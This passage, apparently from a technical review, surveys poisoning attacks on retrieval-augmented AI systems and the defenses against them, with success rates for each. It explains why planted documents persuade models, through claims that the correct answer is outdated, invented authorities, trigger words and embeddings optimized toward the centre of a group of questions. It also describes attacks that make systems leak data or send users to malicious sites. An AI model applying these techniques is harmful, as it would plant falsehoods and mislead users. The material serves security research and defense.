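Hu and colleagues found a much smaller effect from reranking alone, which reduced Confundo's attack success rate from 88% to 78%. In their test, the reranker appears to have reordered the retrieved chunks without discarding any, so the model would still have received the planted text. A reranker that selects a few chunks from a longer list has more opportunity to remove it.

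Some systems use a language model as the reranker, and planted instructions can influence it too. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered product descriptions to make a shopping assistant recommend the products. They used Qwen3-8B both to rerank the results and to write the recommendations. They tested seven attacks on products originally ranked sixth or tenth.

About a fifth of the altered products that had ranked tenth fell out of the top ten at the first search, because the added text weakened their match with the customer's query. Products altered with plain commands were the least likely to stay, with only 59% remaining in the top ten. In a separate test that held the search results fixed, the reranker moved altered products up the list, which raised the attacks' success by 16.5 points on average. Passing only the top five products to the final model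 then lowered it by 4.6 points. In the complete system, attacks that optimized individual tokens succeeded less than 2% of the time, but persuasive text written by a language model remained effective.

### From the top ten to the answer

In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian planted one document for each of 3,452 questions in a 361,000-passage version of Natural Questions and 6,980 questions in the full MS MARCO collection of 8.8 million passages. The usual Natural Questions collection has 21 million passages, so the smaller version gave the planted documents less competition. All the documents planted in a collection shared one index, and they made up 0.96% of the Natural Questions collection. The attacker knew the retriever's internal parameters, and Llama 2 7B wrote the answers.

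The planted document reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions on Natural Questions and 81.3% on MS MARCO. The system's responses supported the false answer for 57.5% and 54.8% of questions, respectively, as judged by GPT-4. The document reached the top ten for an average of 64.7% of questions on Natural Questions across five retrievers that the attacker had not optimized for.

Qian then added defenses to the Natural Questions system:

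| Defense | Planted document in top ten | ASR | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 57.5% | None |
| Reranker | 73.2% | 46.8% | 120 milliseconds |
| Keywords and embeddings combined | 79.2% | 52.3% | Not given |
| Combined retrieval and reranker | 67.3% | 41.5% | 120 milliseconds |
| The same, plus a vote among answers from 5 separate passages | 67.3% | 25.6% | 6 times the original response time |
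| The same, plus a vote among answers from 10 separate passages | 67.3% | 21.3% | 11 times the original response time |

The vote brought the largest single reduction, but the model must answer separately for every passage. That might be acceptable for a legal research tool but too slow for a customer-service chat. An attacker who optimized for both combined retrieval and the reranker raised the attack success rate from 41.5% to 44.1%. Qian tested this attack only against the smallest of three rerankers, and not against the vote.

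Without defenses, the attack success rate on Natural Questions was 27.1 points lower than the rate at which the planted document ranked in the top ten. The model read only the top five passages, which included the planted document for 76.8% of questions. Cases where it ranked sixth to tenth therefore account for 7.8 points of the gap. In the remaining 19.3 points, the planted text reached the model, but the judge did not count the answer as a success. About 18% of all failures involved well-established facts, such as the speed of light, where the model kept to its parametric knowledge.

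The true gap may be wider. In a control test, Qian planted optimized passages that contained no false claim, and the judge still counted 21.3% of the answers as successful attacks. The rate under the strongest defense was the same, so it is unclear how many of the successes counted under that defense were real.

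## How one document outweighs the correct ones

Qian's test showed that a model with a planted document in its context can still rely on the genuine passages or its parametric knowledge. The earliest attacks avoided this problem by filling the top-k results with planted text. Later attacks use a single document and depend on its claims about the competing evidence.

### From five documents to one

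Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG attack normally plants five documents for each target question in a system that retrieves five. Each document contains the question followed by a short passage stating the false answer. On Natural Questions, planted documents took 96% of the top-five places, so the model usually received almost nothing else. With Google's PaLM 2 generating the answers and 100 target questions per dataset, the attack success rate (ASR) was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. In an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, nearly eight times as large as the usual one, the attack still succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions targets.

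These figures say little about how a model handles conflicting evidence, because it saw hardly any. In a more informative test, Zou and colleagues fixed the number of planted texts among the five that the model read:

| Planted texts among the five | ASR, Natural Questions | ASR, HotpotQA | ASR, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
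| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

An attack can succeed even when poisoned texts are a minority of those retrieved. On Natural Questions, one poisoned text was enough for the attack to succeed on nearly half of the questions. A second raised the success rate by 28 percentage points, more than the third and fourth combined.

One likely reason is that many of the genuine passages do not contain the answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025, a different team from the one that studied deep-research agents), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examined the top five passages for 50 Natural Questions queries in a system that had not been attacked. Only a few queries had four relevant passages, and most had fewer than three. A planted text therefore often competes with just one or two correct passages, while the others cover a related topic but don't answer the question.

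Retrieving more passages weakens PoisonedRAG but doesn't stop it. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages per question on HotpotQA, the five planted texts made up about 10% of the retrieved text, and the attack still succeeded 41% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues designed CorruptRAG for an attacker who can add only one text per question. One version uses fixed wording, and in the other a language model rewrites the text as ordinary prose. They tested both on 100 questions from Natural Questions, using the full collection of 2.7 million passages, with GPT-4o-mini answering from the top five. The fixed version reached an ASR of 97% and the rewritten one 95%, compared with 69% for a single PoisonedRAG text. The retriever returned each of the three texts for 98 or 99% of questions, so nearly all of the difference arose after retrieval, when the model processed the text.

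Some recent attacks still need more than one document. The attack in *Semantic Chameleon*, for example, uses pairs.

### Why a single document persuades

A document can often mislead a model just by contradicting the correct ones. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested encyclopedia-style passages that stated a wrong answer and did nothing else to persuade. When GPT-5-mini was given one such passage along with nine others, it failed on 49.3% of the questions that it answered correctly without the planted passage. That is close to the 48% that Zou and colleagues measured with a much older model. An outdated or mistaken page that nobody planted could have the same effect.

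The stronger attacks also include a reason to favor the false claim. CorruptRAG's poisoned text mentions the correct answer, describes it as outdated, and states that newer data support the false one. This explains in advance why other retrieved passages give the correct answer instead. The explanation is plausible because people often use retrieval to get newer information than the model learned in training.

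The effect does not depend on any one word. Zhang and colleagues deleted key terms such as "outdated" and "latest" one at a time, and the attack success rate on Natural Questions never fell below 91%. An attacker could therefore easily evade a filter that looks for such words.

AuthChain, the attack from *One Shot Dominance* (2025), builds a more complete case for the false answer. A language model first identifies what the question asks for, which people or things it mentions and how they are related. It then writes a passage that covers all of these, and another model checks for gaps. Finally, the attack adds a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution. The endorsement is meant to overcome the answering model's parametric knowledge, and the chain of evidence to compete with the other passages. If a question requires several facts, each genuine passage may supply only one,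 whereas the planted passage connects them all.

Across six models, AuthChain's average ASR was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. The high figure on HotpotQA fits the explanation, since its questions require several facts. But a single PoisonedRAG text also does better on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions, so the benchmark may be easier to attack. The evidence chain alone beat two earlier attacks by 10.2 to 18.8 points, and the full document beat them by 21.7 to 46.5 points, which suggests that the endorsement and date also contribute a good deal. Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect in research agents, which adopted false conclusions more often from documents styled as research papers than from apparent social media posts.

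ToxicRAG, by Lu and colleagues, invents a reason for the answer to have changed, whereas CorruptRAG merely asserts that the old answer is out of date. ToxicRAG's passages say that the correct answer used to be the standard one, describe made-up events that overturned it, and list authorities that supposedly agree on the new answer. One example concerns the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, in which Greg Wise played Mr. Willoughby. The planted passage acknowledges that early cast lists credited Wise, then claims that newly cataloged studio contracts give the role to Hugh Grant.

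With four small models, ToxicRAG's attack success rate was 86 to 91% on Natural Questions, 74 to 80% on HotpotQA and 61 to 63% on MS MARCO. Asking for 25 authorities instead of 5 made little difference. Letting the attacking model revise the document several times also made little difference, so the first draft already had most of the effect.

The lower result on MS MARCO seems to come more from failed retrieval than from models rejecting the planted text. Planted text reached the top five results for only 66% of those questions, so an attack success rate of 61 to 63% means the models gave the false answer more than nine times in ten when planted text was present.

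AdversarialCoT, another attack from 2026, imitates reasoning. Its planted document leads the model through a series of steps to the false conclusion.

### CorruptRAG against four defenses

Zhang and colleagues tested CorruptRAG against four defenses. They also tested a planted command that tells the model which answer to give, and a single PoisonedRAG text. The table gives the ASR on Natural Questions before and after each defense, where they reported it:

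| Defense | Planted command | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, fixed | CorruptRAG, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the user's question before the search | Not reported | 69% → 65% | 97% → 91% | 95% → 90% |
| Tell the model to ignore instructions in the passages | 78% → 63% | Not reported | 94% → 94% | 93% → 92% |
| Remove passages that a second model identifies as containing instructions | 85% → 6% | Not reported | 97% → 94% | 95% → 92% |
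| Add five correct texts per question and retrieve ten passages | Not reported | 69% → 14% | 97% → 80% | 95% → 81% |

The second and third defenses look for commands, but CorruptRAG texts contain false statements and no commands. The second model therefore flagged only 10% of them, compared with 95% of the planted commands. On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, it flagged none of the CorruptRAG texts.

Rewording the question lowered the ASR more on MS MARCO, from 92% to 74% for the fixed version and from 96% to 79% for the rewritten version. Much of that drop came from the retriever, which returned the fixed version for 95% of the original questions but only 82% of the reworded ones.

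The fourth defense gives the clearest comparison of how persuasive the poisoned texts are. For each question, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write five texts supporting the correct answer and added them to the knowledge base. PoisonedRAG's ASR on HotpotQA fell from 83% to 1%, but both versions of CorruptRAG still succeeded on 74% of the questions. PoisonedRAG's texts only offer a different answer, so they lose force as more passages contradict them, whereas CorruptRAG's texts include a warning that many sources will repeat the old answer.

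No operator could use this fourth defense as tested, because it requires knowing in advance which question the attacker has chosen and what the correct answer is. The study reports only attack success for this test, so it is unclear how many of the added texts reached the model. Increasing the number of existing passages retrieved from 5 to 30 left the attack success rate about the same.

### The same attacks in different tests

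Several teams have now tested the same attacks on Natural Questions with one document per question, and their results differ widely:

| Attack | ASR in the study that introduced it | ASR in the ToxicRAG study | ASR in other studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 48% | 30–46% | 34%; 52–69% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed | 89–97% | 47–58% | None |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85–95% | 73–77% | 83% |
| AuthChain | 78% | 80–83% | 58% |
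| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | The same study | None |

Ranges cover the models in a study, and the 78% for AuthChain is an average over six models. In the last column, the 34% and 58% come from Zhao and colleagues, the 52 to 69% from Zhang and colleagues, and the 83% from Korn.

#### Small collections

Lu and colleagues used a small index for Natural Questions, which should have helped the attacker. The index held little more than one clean passage per question, so a planted document had to outweigh roughly one correct passage. In the full collection, it might have to outweigh two or more, including passages that the benchmark's creators never marked as relevant.

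Their HotpotQA index had two clean passages per question, and their MS MARCO index had about 91. ToxicRAG's attack success rate was lowest on MS MARCO, which suggests that more clean passages may protect the system, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues enlarged the HotpotQA index from 1,000 to 100,000 passages. ToxicRAG's results varied less than those of CorruptRAG's fixed version, but each point came from a single run, and even the largest index held only about 2% of the full collection.

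#### What counts as a success

CorruptRAG did worse in the ToxicRAG study than in its own, and a small index cannot explain the gap. Different scoring rules probably explain part of it. Zhang and colleagues asked a judge model whether the response contained the attacker's answer, whereas Lu and colleagues required the response to adopt that answer. The stricter rule matters for CorruptRAG because its text mentions both the correct and the false answer, and a model may repeat both while rejecting the false one.

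In Korn's tests of ordinary RAG with GPT-5-mini, about 92% of responses to the rewritten CorruptRAG attack mentioned the attacker's answer, close to the 95% in the original study. Under a stricter rule that excluded responses that mentioned the false answer but gave the correct one, the attack success rate was 83%.

Zou and colleagues found the same problem when they planted a passage saying that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe". GPT-4 repeated this but added that Andrew Lloyd Webber had composed it in reality. The automatic check counted the attack as a success because the response contained the attacker's answer. When the researchers read the responses themselves, GPT-4's attack success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

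String matching can also miss successful attacks, for example when the attacker's answer is "2" and the model writes "two". On MS MARCO, Zhang and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 58% for a single PoisonedRAG text by string matching, 69% with a judge model and 73% by reading the responses.

A supposedly false answer may be correct. Korn used a language model to look for such cases and dropped 229 questions because the attacker's answer was also valid, leaving 921. Studies that let a language model choose the false answers without this check may count some correct responses as successful attacks.

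#### Chance

Most of these studies use 100 questions per benchmark, so an ASR of 80% has a 95% margin of about 8 points either way from sampling error alone. Lu and colleagues reported an ASR of 88% for ToxicRAG in their main test and 71% in a later comparison of retrievers, with the same model, retriever and stated settings. ToxicRAG's lead over AuthChain with that model was only 5 points. The attacks may also have faced different questions, because the program did not fix the random sample. The study is good evidence that a story of revised knowledge can mislead small models, but weak evidence that it works better than AuthChain.

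#### Known questions and short answers

In all of these tests, the attacker writes the document for a particular question. CorruptRAG also assumes that the attacker knows the correct answer, which is realistic, since anyone who can use the system can ask it first. Predicting the exact wording of other people's questions is harder. The rewording test above suggests that CorruptRAG loses between 1 and 18 points when the wording differs, depending on the benchmark and version.

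Most of the benchmark questions have short factual answers, such as a name or a number, and such questions seem especially easy to attack. Korn tested four systems and found that the questions on which all four were vulnerable tended to have short correct answers, with a median of 15 characters. The questions on which the attack failed tended to have longer answers with several parts, with a median of 56 characters. A false document may therefore do less harm when a user asks for an explanation than when they ask for a date, although Korn did not test explanations directly.

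#### Older and smaller models

Lu and colleagues used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the CorruptRAG results come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. GPT-4o, a larger model from the same year, did a little better. The ASR against it on Natural Questions was 89% for the fixed version and 85% for the rewritten one, the lowest of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

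Newer models are not necessarily more resistant to the attack. GPT-5-mini came out about a year after GPT-4o-mini, and the attack still succeeded against it on 83% of questions in ordinary RAG. Resistance does vary by model family. Korn cites a benchmark in which Claude models were markedly more resistant than others, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product in the search-agent tests described earlier. None of the five studies covered here tested a leading model from the second half of 2026, so the attacks may succeed less often against the best current systems.

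### How the design of the system changes the result

Korn's study avoids several of these problems. It has more questions, uses the full collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, and keeps the model the same while changing the system around it. Even if all 921 planted documents shared one index, they would make up 0.03% of it. Korn kept only questions for which the retriever found a correct passage in the clean top ten, so the model always had some genuine evidence unless the planted document displaced it.

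He compared four designs, all running on GPT-5-mini:

- Ordinary RAG retrieves ten passages once, and the model answers from them.
- A search agent decides for itself what to search for, can reword its searches, and stops when it thinks it has enough evidence.
- A debate system gives each of the ten retrieved passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies answer, read one another's replies and revise their own. Another copy then combines the results.
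- A recursive language model receives every passage from any article that appears in the top 100 results, typically about 2,600 passages. It writes code to search and compare them, and calls further copies of the model to read selected parts.

Each system faced two attacks that promoted the same false answer. The first was the plain false passage described above. The second was the rewritten version of CorruptRAG. The success rates below cover only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack and for which it retrieved the planted text:

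| Design | Correct without an attack | ASR, plain false passage | ASR, CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Search agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Three of the designs were almost equally accurate on clean data, but CorruptRAG's success rates against them differed by up to 57.5 points.

The search agent resisted plain false passages well, probably because it could look for further evidence. Zou and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect when they tested PoisonedRAG, with five poisoned texts per question, on an agent that alternated between reasoning and searching. The attack succeeded 72% of the time on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO, compared with 91 to 99% in ordinary RAG.

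#### Retrieval or persuasion

CorruptRAG has two advantages over the plain false passage. It opens with the target question, so the retriever almost always returns it, whereas the plain passage reached the top ten for only about 61.5% of questions. It is also more persuasive. Korn separated the two effects by looking at the questions for which the system retrieved both kinds of text:

persuasion effect = ASR of CorruptRAG − ASR of the plain passage, on those questions

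retrieval effect = difference in ASR on all questions − persuasion effect

| Design | Difference in ASR on all questions | Retrieval effect | Persuasion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 50.2 points | 18.0 | 32.2 |
| Search agent | 34.5 points | 4.3 | 30.2 |
| Debate | 17.7 points | 19.5 | −1.8 |
| Recursive | 8.4 points | 0.2 | 8.2 |

Persuasion accounts for about two-thirds of CorruptRAG's advantage in ordinary RAG and almost all of it against the search agent. Making a plain false passage easier to retrieve would help an attacker little against the agent, because the agent seldom adopted the passage's claim even when it found it. The recursive system already retrieved the plain passage 94.5% of the time, which left almost no room for better retrieval to make a difference.

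The split explains why CorruptRAG beats a plain false passage, but not how much danger would remain without the persuasive wording. In ordinary RAG, the plain passage still misled the model on about half of the questions for which the system retrieved it.

#### The debate system

The persuasive wording had a measurable effect on every system except the debate system, where the estimated effect was −1.8 points (95% interval −7.2 to 3.8). A likely explanation is that only one of the ten copies receives the planted passage. The other nine receive that copy's reply, which may leave out the claim that other sources are outdated.

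But even without an attack, the system gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions. It offered several answers without choosing one for 29.6% and gave no answer for 11.7%. Under CorruptRAG, the share with several answers rose to 52.2% and the share with none rose to 19.4%.

Korn warns that his version may be at fault. The original design, MADAM-RAG, used different models. The MADAM-RAG study also described copies that read summaries of the discussion, whereas Korn's copies read the full replies, as in the study's published code. That study reported improvements of up to 15.8% on benchmarks with misinformation. Korn's results are therefore weak evidence against debate in general, though they show that noticing a disagreement is easier than resolving it.

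#### Wrong answers and undecided ones

Korn's published counts suggest that the ASR includes many responses that gave both answers without choosing. For the debate system, he counts 478 successful attacks on all 921 questions, but his judge model classified only 14 responses as incorrect. Most of the other 464 must have been undecided. The table compares the categories, as shares of all 921 questions under CorruptRAG:

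| Design | ASR | Judged incorrect | Gave both answers without choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 83.0% | 72.5% | 10.9% |
| Search agent | 45.9% | 29.3% | 18.2% |
| Debate | 51.9% | 1.5% | 52.2% |
| Recursive | 27.0% | 29.2% | 1.5% |

The second column includes wrong answers other than the attacker's, which is why it can exceed the ASR.

By this count, the search agent and the recursive system gave wrong answers equally often. The recursive system has a lower ASR mainly because it gave fewer undecided responses. How much that helps depends on how the response is used. A person who sees two conflicting answers can check them, like the director in *ConfusedPilot* who saw both sales reports, but a program that acts on the response automatically may be unable to.

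The search agent's wrong answers may also be more convincing. The agent repeated some of the attack's language about outdated sources or newer data in 63% of its incorrect responses, compared with 34% for ordinary RAG. Korn suggests that repeated searching exposes the agent to more of this language. A simpler explanation is that the agent describes its search in its response, so it has more chances to mention what it read.

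#### What the recursive result means

It is unclear why the recursive system did well. Its method of comparing passages may be better, but it also read about 2,600 passages while ordinary RAG read ten, so the planted document was a far smaller part of the evidence. Korn could not give ordinary RAG the same passages because about 90% of these collections were too long for GPT-5-mini to read at once. He proposes repeating the test with a model that can read a million tokens.

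The extra protection slows responses. The median response took 6.4 seconds with ordinary RAG, 11.0 with the search agent and 79.5 with the recursive system. If the main concern is outdated or mistaken pages, the search agent gives most of the benefit and adds less than five seconds to the median response. Against CorruptRAG, even the recursive system answered more than a quarter of the questions incorrectly.

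These results come from one model and one benchmark, and GPT-5-mini probably knew many of the answers from training. The attacks might succeed more often on private company data, where the model has no such knowledge. The attacker in Korn's study also did not know which design the system used. An attacker who knew the design could tailor a document to it, for instance by giving the copies in a debate better arguments to repeat.

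## How many questions one document affects

In most tests so far, the attacker wrote each document for one question. A single document could do more damage if it worked for a whole topic, any question that contains a certain word, or everything users ask.

In *Phantom* (2024), Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues optimized one document to take effect on any question that contains a chosen trigger, an ordinary word or phrase. They used this attack to make ChatRTX, an NVIDIA application that answers questions about a user's own files, leak data or refuse to answer. The reach of such a document depends on how often users type the trigger, and people whose questions don't contain it notice nothing.

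A poisoned document that targets more questions usually does less specific harm, because a short text can hardly contain a different wrong answer to each of a thousand unrelated questions. Attacks on many questions therefore tend to make the system refuse, show a link or repeat a slogan.

### Why one text can match many questions

Suppose q₁ to qₙ are the embeddings of n questions and a is the embedding of a planted text. If the retriever scores texts by the dot product, the text's average score is

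average score = (q₁ · a + … + qₙ · a) / n = q̄ · a

where q̄ is the mean of the question embeddings, the center of the group. The best single text for the whole group is therefore one whose embedding points toward that center. It does not have to make sense to a reader.

How well this works depends on how close together the questions are. If all embeddings have length 1, the highest average similarity that any text can reach equals the length of q̄. For a large group,

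length of q̄ ≈ √(average cosine similarity between pairs of questions)

Suppose the weakest genuine passage in the top-k usually has a similarity score of 0.75 with the question. If the questions share a topic and have an average similarity of 0.64 to one another, a text at their center can average 0.8, which is high enough to compete for a place in the top-k for many of them. If the questions are unrelated and have an average similarity of 0.25, the best text averages only 0.5 and will seldom reach the top-k. A text written for one question can score close to 1 on that question, so targeting more questions generally lowers the score on each. Attackers who want to cover many questions usually sort them into clusters and write one text for each cluster.

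Some retrievers score passages by dot product without first scaling embeddings to the same length, which gives the attacker a second advantage. A text with an unusually long embedding scores well on every question whose embedding points even roughly in the same direction. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) reports embedding lengths for Contriever, a retriever trained without labeled pairs of questions and passages. Planted texts had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. At those lengths, a planted text with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to the question scores as high as an ordinary passage with a cosine similarity of 1. Scoring by cosine similarity removes this advantage because it divides by the length.

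### One text for every question

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, tested how many questions a single passage could affect. They replaced the passage's tokens one at a time, using the retriever's internal parameters to find replacements that raised the passage's average score on a set of training questions. The result was a 50-token string of mostly meaningless words. To make several passages, they clustered the training questions and optimized one passage per cluster.

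The researchers then counted how many new questions had at least one planted text in their top 20 results. No language model wrote answers, so the results measure only retrieval. Many RAG systems pass just five or ten passages to the model, so a text ranked between 11th and 20th would never reach it.

With Contriever, one text reached the top 20 for 84.2% of the 3,452 test questions in Natural Questions (about 2,900). With the four other single-embedding retrievers in the main test, one text did so for at most 1% of them. Zhong and colleagues needed up to 500 passages to reach at least half of the questions with every one of these retrievers, although their abstract refers to "a small number" of passages.

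A text that must include a set message reaches fewer questions. When Zhong and colleagues began each text with a fixed conspiracy slogan, one text reached 11.7% of questions with Contriever, or about 400. Ten texts reached 59.6%, or about 200 questions per text. Fifty texts optimized for BM25, a keyword search method, reached no questions, because a short text cannot contain the rare words of thousands of questions.

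#### The 2025 reproduction

Li and colleagues reran the original code, with five random seeds in most cases. The table gives the share of Natural Questions test questions for which planted text reached the top 20. The numbers in brackets are the questions reached per planted text:

| Retriever | 1 text, 2023 | 1 text, 2025 | 10 texts, 2025 | 50 texts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 80.1% (2,765) | 97.2% (336) | 99.2% (68) |
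| Contriever, further trained on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 48.4% (1,671) | 84.0% (290) | 96.0% (66) |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 1.0% (35) | 14.3% (49) | 34.5% (24) |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 0.0% (0) | 7.0% (24) | 24.4% (17) |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 0.0% (0) | 1.3% (4) | 7.0% (5) |

Most results matched, but the second row did not. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error in the original figure of 0.5% and reported no reply from its authors. If they are right, the 2023 paper made one common retriever look far safer than it was.

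The bracketed numbers show that, with ANCE and DPR, a text aimed at a tenth of the questions reached more of them than a text aimed at all of them. With Contriever, one text already reached most questions, so adding more texts mainly split the same questions among them.

The MS MARCO results from the reproduction do not convert reliably into numbers of questions. The paper lists 6,980 test questions, but every percentage it reports from a single run is a multiple of 1/43, which suggests a test set of 43 questions.

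Li and colleagues also cut the attack's time per text from four hours to 15 minutes by scoring each candidate text against the mean of a batch of questions instead of each question separately. The texts almost never worked on retrievers other than the one they were optimized for, so the attacker must know which retriever the system uses.

#### Attacks without knowledge of the questions

Because an outsider may not know what users ask, Li and colleagues also tested texts aimed at clusters of passages in the knowledge base, assuming that questions lie near the passages that answer them. With both versions of Contriever, planted texts equal to 0.01% of the collection reached the top 20 for more than 80% of questions in ArguAna and FiQA, a financial collection. ArguAna has 8,674 passages, so 0.01% is less than one text. The attack presumably used one, which would have reached the top 20 for more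 than 1,100 of the 1,406 questions. In FiQA, 0.01% is about six texts, each of which would have reached the top 20 for roughly 90 questions on average. The attack barely affected DPR and Dragon+, a newer retriever.

Replacing tokens one by one is slow because each change shifts the whole embedding in ways that are hard to predict. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li et al., 2025) describes an attack that changes the embeddings directly. It takes the document nearest the center of each cluster and trains a small network to alter its token embeddings, making the words as different as possible while keeping the document's position almost unchanged. A second model then turns the result back into text. The process takes about two minutes per document.

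The number of planted documents again started at 0.01% of the collection, which is about 268 documents for Natural Questions and 38 for Touché-2020, a collection of arguments. The success rate on Touché-2020 was high even at 0.01%, but Li and Lupart counted a success whenever a planted document outranked the lowest-ranked relevant one. Touché-2020 averages 19 relevant documents per question, so a planted document could count as a success while ranking far below the top five.

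They also ran a narrower test on up to 100 questions, planting one document for each question's top result. On Natural Questions, planted documents reached the top ten for 49% of the questions, or about half a question per document. With the older token-by-token method, they did so for 77%.

#### Retrievers built from large language models

Many newer retrievers are large language models adapted to produce embeddings. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, attacked six of them, along with Contriever and BGE-M3, which use an older design. They again assumed full access to the retriever and measured only whether planted text reached the top 20 for new questions. They planted 10 or 50 texts, never one. With 50, the results were:

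| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA | Questions per text, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% | 65 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% | 15 |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% | 14 |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% | 10 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% | 8 |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% | 4 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3 |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |

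Texts optimized for one retriever reached less than 1% of questions when used against any other retriever. Larger models tended to be more resistant. On HotpotQA, the attack reached 25.1% of questions with the smallest Qwen3 model and 11.0% with the largest. GTE resisted the attack completely, but nobody outside its developer can say why because its training details are not public.

Some retrievers may be easier to attack partly because their document embeddings are more crowded together. On MS MARCO, crowding and ease of attack had a correlation of 0.91, but this comes from only seven retrievers, and the other two benchmarks did not show a reliable link.

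Chang and colleagues found that newer embedding models were no safer, which seems to conflict with these results, but they aimed each document at only one question. When a retriever places unrelated questions far apart, no single text can be close to all of them, though it can still be close to any one of them. The 2026 tests also used an attack from 2023, and a method designed for the newer retrievers might do better.

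### One text for a small group of questions

*UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured changed answers, not just retrieval. The attack sorts 500 target questions into 100 groups of about five similar ones and plants one text per group. Each text combines a part optimized to get it retrieved with a command that is the same for all groups, such as an instruction to the model to send the user to a malicious website.

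Across four collections of 3.7 to 47.8 million passages, the retriever returned planted text for an average of 93.2% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 81.2%. Each planted text changed an average of 4.1 answers out of a possible five. An earlier attack that plants one text per question needed 500 texts to succeed on 84 to 97% of questions in three of the collections and 100% in HotpotQA, so it changed at most one answer per text.

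In a further test on HotpotQA, Geng and colleagues used 100 poisoned texts to cover up to 2,000 questions, or 20 per text. They report success rates above 90%, which would mean at least 18 changed answers per text on average. This is the highest number of changed answers per text in any study covered here.

On some collections, the attack worked much better when similar questions were grouped together. On MS MARCO, with five passages retrieved, it succeeded on 73.2% of questions in groups of similar questions but only 43.8% in random groups. Larger groups also lowered the success rate. A standard clustering method produced two large groups with 54 questions between them, and the two texts written for these groups succeeded on only 52.1% of the questions. That rate was lower than with groups of five, but each text still changed about 14 answers. An attacker who cares about total damage may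 therefore accept a lower success rate on each question.

HotpotQA was unusually easy to attack, at least with Contriever, the default retriever. Random groups did almost as well there as similar ones. Even 100 PoisonedRAG texts, each written for a single question, succeeded on 69.2% of the 500 questions, or about 3.5 questions per text. On the other three collections, such texts changed fewer than one answer each. The figure of 18 answers per text comes from HotpotQA, so it may not hold elsewhere.

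The DPR retrievers had resisted a single text aimed at all questions, but they were vulnerable to texts aimed at five questions each. Against these retrievers, the attack succeeded on about 60% of HotpotQA questions, or three per text. Retrieving more passages failed as a defense. With one text per question, extra passages dilute the planted one, but here they can include texts written for neighboring groups of questions, all with the same command.

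Three assumptions favor the attacker. Geng and colleagues knew the retriever's parameters, and their main results cover only the questions they had optimized the texts for. When a language model reworded the questions, success fell from 73.2% to 53.4% on MS MARCO, but by less than 7 points on Natural Questions and Wikipedia and not at all on HotpotQA. The attack also relied on commands, which worked well on GPT-4o and older models but almost never on the newer models in the search-agent tests described earlier.

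### Images of pages

Some systems index screenshots of document pages so that the model can see charts and tables. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) planted one image in such a system. They slightly changed the pixels of an ordinary page so that it would match the target questions and steer the model's reply. Their main collection had 1,000 pages and 100 questions, and the system normally retrieved only one page per question.

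They compared CLIP-L, a widely used general model for matching images and text, with ColPali and GME, two models suited to retrieving document pages. The table shows how often the planted image came first in the results:

| Target | CLIP-L | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 100% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Two questions, each with its own false answer | 100% | 50–60% | 40–50% |
| Five similar questions | 80–88% | 12–20% | 20–24% |
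| All questions, tested on 20 new ones | 90–98% | 0% | 0% |

With CLIP-L, the image aimed at five questions reached four or more of them, and the image aimed at all questions reached 18 to 20 of the 20 new ones. With ColPali and GME, an image aimed at five questions ranked first for about one of them, so targeting more questions gained the attacker almost nothing. If the system had retrieved five pages instead of one, the same images would have reached about three questions each.

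Shereen and colleagues mostly tested the model's reply separately, by giving it the planted image as its only context. The image aimed at all questions then usually produced the attacker's reply almost word for word. A model that also sees other pages is harder to steer. In one test with CLIP-L, the image lost its effect when the system retrieved five pages, though optimizing the image for five pages restored some of the effect.

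An attacker who did not know the models could target a single question by asking an image generator for a suitable page. Images made this way with Gemini 2.5 Flash always ranked first for the target question in CLIP-L and GME. None of the methods that worked without knowing the models could produce an image that was effective for all questions.

### One false fact behind several questions

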